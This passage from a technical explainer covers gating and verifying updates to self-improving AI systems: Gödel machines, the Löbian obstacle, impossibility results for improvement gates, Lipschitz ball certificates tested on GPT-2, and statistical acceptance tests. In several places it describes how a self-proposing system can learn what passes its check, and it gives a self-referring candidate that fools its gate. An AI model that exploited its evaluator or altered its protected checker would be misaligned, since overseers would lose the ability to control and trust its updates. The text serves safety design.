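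Another option, between a proof and a release test, is to prove something about each input as it arrives. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this mainly for neural networks that analyse graphs, such as sets of linked research papers. Its program makes learned adjustments inside an existing network. Before releasing an answer, the program proves that no label's probability has fallen by more than a set factor from what the old network would have given. If the proof fails, the program releases the old network's answer instead. The guarantee covers every input the system receives, but it is only relative to the old network's answer, which may be wrong. In the main experiment, answers took 1.42 times as long as with the old network alone.

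The harmful update makes the small network break its rule on about 0.2% of the input square. If all inputs were equally likely, a release test with a 1% limit on violations would correctly pass the update. But anyone who can choose the inputs can make the network break the rule every time. Violations would also be frequent without an attacker if the system moved to a place where inputs near (1,0) are common. Requiring a proof over the whole square would have blocked the update in both situations.

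## Systems that approve their own updates

So far, people have decided whether to install each update. A system could instead propose changes to itself, run the check and install whatever passes. The safety invariant would then have to hold through a long series of updates that nobody reviews, and the program that proposes them may learn what passes the check.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one part that acts in the world, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect.

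The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. The machine installs a rewrite once it has proved that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code

Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the value of keeping it already counts any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that switching now beats waiting. The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms, time and memory.

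An update can provably raise expected utility and still break a safety invariant. Suppose the harmful update to the small network adds 0.01 to the reward on every input, each violation of the rule subtracts 1, and all inputs are equally likely. Violations occur on 1/512 of the inputs, so they subtract about 0.002 on average, and expected utility still rises. A Gödel machine with this utility function could prove that and install the update, while a verifier would reject it. With a penalty of 6, the machine would reject this update too, but it would still accept one that broke the rule half as often.

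*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a related failure. Its example is a program that learns to classify numbers with polynomials and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Each change can be provably useful by that measure. But without a limit on the degree, the program can eventually fit almost any data, so a good fit no longer indicates that it will do well on new examples. Wang and colleagues require each update to improve results on validation data by a set margin and to keep the range of functions the program can represent below a cap. The cap is an invariant that the program has to check separately from usefulness.

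### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose two versions of a system use the same proof rules, S, which include ordinary arithmetic. The new version takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. The old version, which has to approve the new one, might argue as follows:

1. The new version acts only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
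3. Therefore every action the new version takes is safe.

The old version can't prove step 2 in S. Write □A for "S proves A". Step 2 requires □A → A for every statement A that says an action is safe. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is that if S proves □A → A, then S also proves A. The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, constructed so that L is equivalent to □L → A:

1. Anyone who has a proof of L in S can extend it to a proof of A, because L gives □L → A, and checking the proof of L confirms □L. S can carry out this reasoning too, so S proves □L → □A.
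2. Suppose S also proves □A → A. Then S proves □L → A.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
4. S can check that proof, so it proves □L. Combined with □L → A, this proves A.

This argument holds whether or not A is true. If S proved □A → A for every statement A, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "cutting the brakes is safe". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

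*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the practical consequences of this problem, building on work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine may act once it has established A, and it builds an assistant that searches for proofs using the same rules. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine has now established □A, the statement that A is provable, but it can't conclude A. It has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

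Designers who trust S can program the machine to treat □A as permission to act. This works for a single statement but not for general claims such as "step n is safe for every n", which a system that approves its successors needs. Weaver shows that S can prove "for every n, S proves that step n is safe" without being able to prove "step n is safe for every n".

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows the obstacle in a toy model. A program can be offered either chocolate or another program as its successor, and it accepts or rejects the offer. It wins if it and every later successor in the chain accept chocolate. One program accepts chocolate, but accepts a successor only if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that the successor wins. This program wins, but it rejects an exact copy of itself. To prove that the copy wins, Peano arithmetic would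 have to prove that it never certifies a loser, and therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

An improved program compares its successor with itself. Saying no to chocolate counts as losing in one step, accepting a program that says no counts as losing in two, and so on. The program accepts a successor if there is a proof in arithmetic that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. It accepts its own copy, because a copy can't lose sooner than the original. Anyone who believes arithmetic is sound can then prove, from outside, that the improved program wins.

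Other proposals change the logic. Weaver adds a notion of "assertible" statements. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible but has no general rule that assertible statements are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two that avoid the problem.

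### Why a fixed outside checker avoids the obstacle

Nobody has to trust an updated neural network's reasoning, because the network doesn't prove anything. A certificate checker works directly from the new weights, without relying on another system's proof that the safety rule holds. This is the line-by-line check that Weaver's machine needs, and it takes little computation when the certificate is small.

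People still need to show that the checker is sound, but they can use mathematics stronger than the checker's own rules. If the checker never changes, they have to do this only once. After 1,000 updates, the current network is safe because the checker examined its weights, regardless of what earlier versions were like.

A system can be trusted to approve its own updates only if it can't change the checker, the specification or the network file after the check. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "protected verification layer" for the components that the system may not modify. A proposal to replace the checker needs separate approval, because the old checker was built to examine networks and can't establish that a new checker is sound.

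The property also has to be specific, such as "this network meets this contract," which concerns a fixed list of weights. Proving that "this agent and all the agents it creates will act safely" requires reasoning about programs that don't exist yet, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Even an outside gate can't decide everything about arbitrary programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate V that compares the current program p with a proposed program q and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". They give a program a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. An improvement is any change that raises the score.

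The theorem is that no such gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. To prove it, suppose that a gate V does, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now write q as follows:

- Run V on the pair (p, q).
- If V accepts, output 0.
- If V rejects, output 1.

The program q refers to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. It always stops because V always stops. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, scores 0 and is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement. V is wrong in both cases, so no such gate exists.

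Moser and colleagues also proved this in Lean. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program can score higher than another. The argument is close to Rice's theorem, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. But it also constructs a candidate that the gate misjudges, because the candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted. This is an extreme form of a system learning to exploit its evaluator.

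The problem remains if the system searches for one good update instead of judging each candidate. It also remains if the gate is randomised and errs at most a third of the time, because a program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

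A gate can be sound even if it rejects some good updates. Rejecting every update avoids approving bad ones, but requiring a valid proof of improvement is more useful. Moser and colleagues show that any gate requiring such a proof misses infinitely many improvements. A proof that program q improves on program p must show that p fails, and p may fail by running forever. No fixed set of sound proof rules can prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does.

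A complete verifier can still decide every linear rule about a ReLU network despite the theorem, because the network finishes after a fixed number of operations and can't run the verifier inside itself. But if an update can also change the software around the network, the candidate may be an arbitrary program, and the theorem applies.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

The gate can also make exact decisions if it counts only outputs that arrive within T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. It can then run every candidate and pick one with a higher measured score whenever one exists. The self-referring candidate no longer prevents an exact decision, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

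But the measured score may differ from the one that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that gives up slow correct answers for fewer fast ones. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
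| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and loses another slow answer. The gate accepts all three updates because it never counted slow answers. None of the programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit to reveal the lost answers. It is an open question how quickly the true score can fall if the proposing system adapts to the schedule of these evaluations.

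Verifying every version of a self-updating system against a fixed safety specification preserves the specified properties through any number of updates, but behaviour the specification doesn't cover can get worse with each one. People should therefore periodically test that behaviour and compare it with that of both the original version and the previous one.

### Can a fallible gate allow unlimited updates?

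A gate that is wrong only occasionally may still be acceptable for one update. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens over an endless series. At update n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal and tₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two requirements:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
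- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so the system never stops accepting safe updates.

Scrivens argues that a sound verifier can meet both requirements but a classifier can't. A classifier here is a gate that judges each update by a few numbers computed from it, called features. The main assumption, called overlap, is that any set of feature values that can occur for safe updates can also occur for unsafe ones.

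Overlap between the features of safe and unsafe updates can limit how many safe updates the gate accepts. Suppose no feature value is more than ten times as common among safe updates as among unsafe ones. Then tₙ is at most 10 δₙ, whichever feature values the gate accepts. If the δs add up to 0.05, the ts add up to at most 0.5, so the expected number of safe updates accepted is at most 0.5, however long the gate runs.

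In general, the ratio may have no upper limit. Scrivens then uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, to prove that

tₙ ≤ C δₙ^β

where β is less than 1 and C measures how different the two groups are. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and extreme ratios are rare enough, β can be close enough to 1 for the ts to have a finite total.

Scrivens also calculates limits for a finite number of updates. The table assumes that the features of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves one standard deviation apart and that the δs add up to 1. The last column assumes a sound verifier that accepts half of all safe updates.

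| Proposals | Largest total of the ts for a classifier | Total for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

The impossibility result has several exceptions:

- The permitted risk may shrink more slowly, for example as 1/(n (ln n)²). This still has a finite total, but the best classifier may then meet both requirements. With bell curves like those above, its total still grows far more slowly than the verifier's.
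- The features may separate safe updates from unsafe ones perfectly.
- The weights may take only separate values, as in a quantised network.
- Engineers may confine updates to a safe weight region before the gate sees them.
- A system that makes 100 updates or fewer may get enough use out of a classifier.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the features a gate uses overlap for safe and unsafe updates. The distance between a new network and an approved one is also a feature, and if every network within some distance is safe, the two groups don't overlap in that range. A gate that accepts networks by that distance is a classifier in the ordinary sense, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The important distinction is between features that mix safe and unsafe updates and features proven to separate them.

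### The Lipschitz ball check

Scrivens's example of a sound verifier is a gate of this kind. It starts from a network that engineers have already proved safe with a margin m. L is a Lipschitz constant for the weights, so changing the weights by a distance d changes the relevant output by at most Ld. The gate accepts any network whose weights lie within

r = m / L

of the approved ones. Inside that ball the output changes by less than m, so it can't cross the safety limit. Each check takes one distance calculation.

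In the small network, m is 0.5. If only the two output weights can change, L is 1, so the radius is 0.5. This is the same limit Ugare and colleagues' theorem gave for reusing the old proof. The gate likewise accepts the harmless update and rejects the harmful one, along with some safe updates.

The gate meets Scrivens's second requirement because it can accept infinitely many updates inside this ball. But all of them stay within 0.5 of the original weights, so accepting infinitely many doesn't mean the network can improve without limit. The requirement also counts safe updates whether or not they improve the network.

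To update the network further, engineers have to prove a new margin and compute a new ball. After the harmless update, y can reach 1.2, so the margin and the new radius are both 0.3. If a program moved the centre of the ball but kept the old radius of 0.5, it would accept output weights of 1.6 and 1.1, which break the rule.

### What the GPT-2 test established

Scrivens tested the ball check on GPT-2, using LoRA fine-tuning with 147,456 adjustable weights. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity on held-out text stayed below twice that of the fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 16 means that the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, so the limit was 32.6 and the margin was 16.3.

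The test therefore measured average prediction quality. A model could pass it and still give dangerous advice, because fluent harmful text can be as easy to predict as fluent harmless text.

Scrivens estimated L by changing the weights in 100 random directions, measuring the effect on perplexity and multiplying the result by a safety factor of 5, which gave L = 0.168. The formula gives a radius of about 97 for this value, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of fine-tuned weights. All 50 random networks tested inside the smaller ball met the perplexity limit, as did 92 of the 100 tested outside it.

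The result is not a proof because L has to cover the steepest direction, and random directions will probably miss it. Suppose perplexity changes along only one direction in the space of 147,456 weights. A typical random direction has 1/384 of its length along that one, so the best of 100 random probes, multiplied by 5, would still give an estimate of L about 28 times too low. Training also follows slopes rather than moving weights at random, and a malicious update could follow the steepest slope.

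The 50 successful tests have the same limitation. Scrivens says the guarantee depends on the estimated constant being a valid upper bound, and reports unconditional guarantees only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

Scrivens also derives a formula for the constant from a transformer's weights. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the most that later layers can amplify a change, but the published radii leave this factor out. The radius per layer for GPT-2, for example, is 0.00018, which is 0.3 divided by 12 layers and by the layer constant of 142.5. These radii establish safety only if the later layers never amplify a change. An engineer who receives a ball certificate should therefore ask how the supplier obtained L and whether it covers every direction, every input in the specification and the whole network.

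### Replacing proof with measurement

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. It drops the proof requirement and uses test results to decide which versions to develop further. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents of this type favour versions with high scores on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that these versions will also produce better modifications later. A higher score does not prove that a version will do so, or that it still obeys a safety rule.

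The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues also measures improvement, but it limits the chance of being misled by luck. For each update, it fixes the candidate first, then compares it with the current version on fresh samples. The allowed chance of wrongly accepting candidate k is

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

This allows a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth. These add up to 5% over an unlimited number of tests, so the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. Rejected candidates count as tests too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

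Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 100 classes from ImageNet. Each test drew 25,000 images from a fixed pool. In the first test, the candidate got 3,941 images right that the current version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 954, so the system installed the candidate. The next candidate, trained from the new version, had scored 0.4 percentage points higher on development data, but in its test the counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the current version. Two tests show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

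In a larger experiment, programs repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. With only a brief screening test, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on each candidate also accepted none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine, so this experiment doesn't show that dividing the error allowance was necessary.

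Shrinking allowances also make real improvements harder to accept. In one simulated setting with at most 512 samples, the test detected an average gain of 0.10 in 28.7% of cases at the 5% level, but in only 4.6% at the stricter level used for the tenth candidate. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite. The same arithmetic limits Scrivens's classifiers. Collecting more evidence for later candidates can avoid this problem, but the amount needed keeps growing.

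The certificate covers an average score, and Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't bound catastrophic losses. The procedure could therefore accept the harmful update, as an ordinary release test could. A system that updates itself should install a candidate only if it passes both a statistical test of usefulness and a sound verifier's check of the safety invariant. Both the test and the verifier should be in the protected layer.
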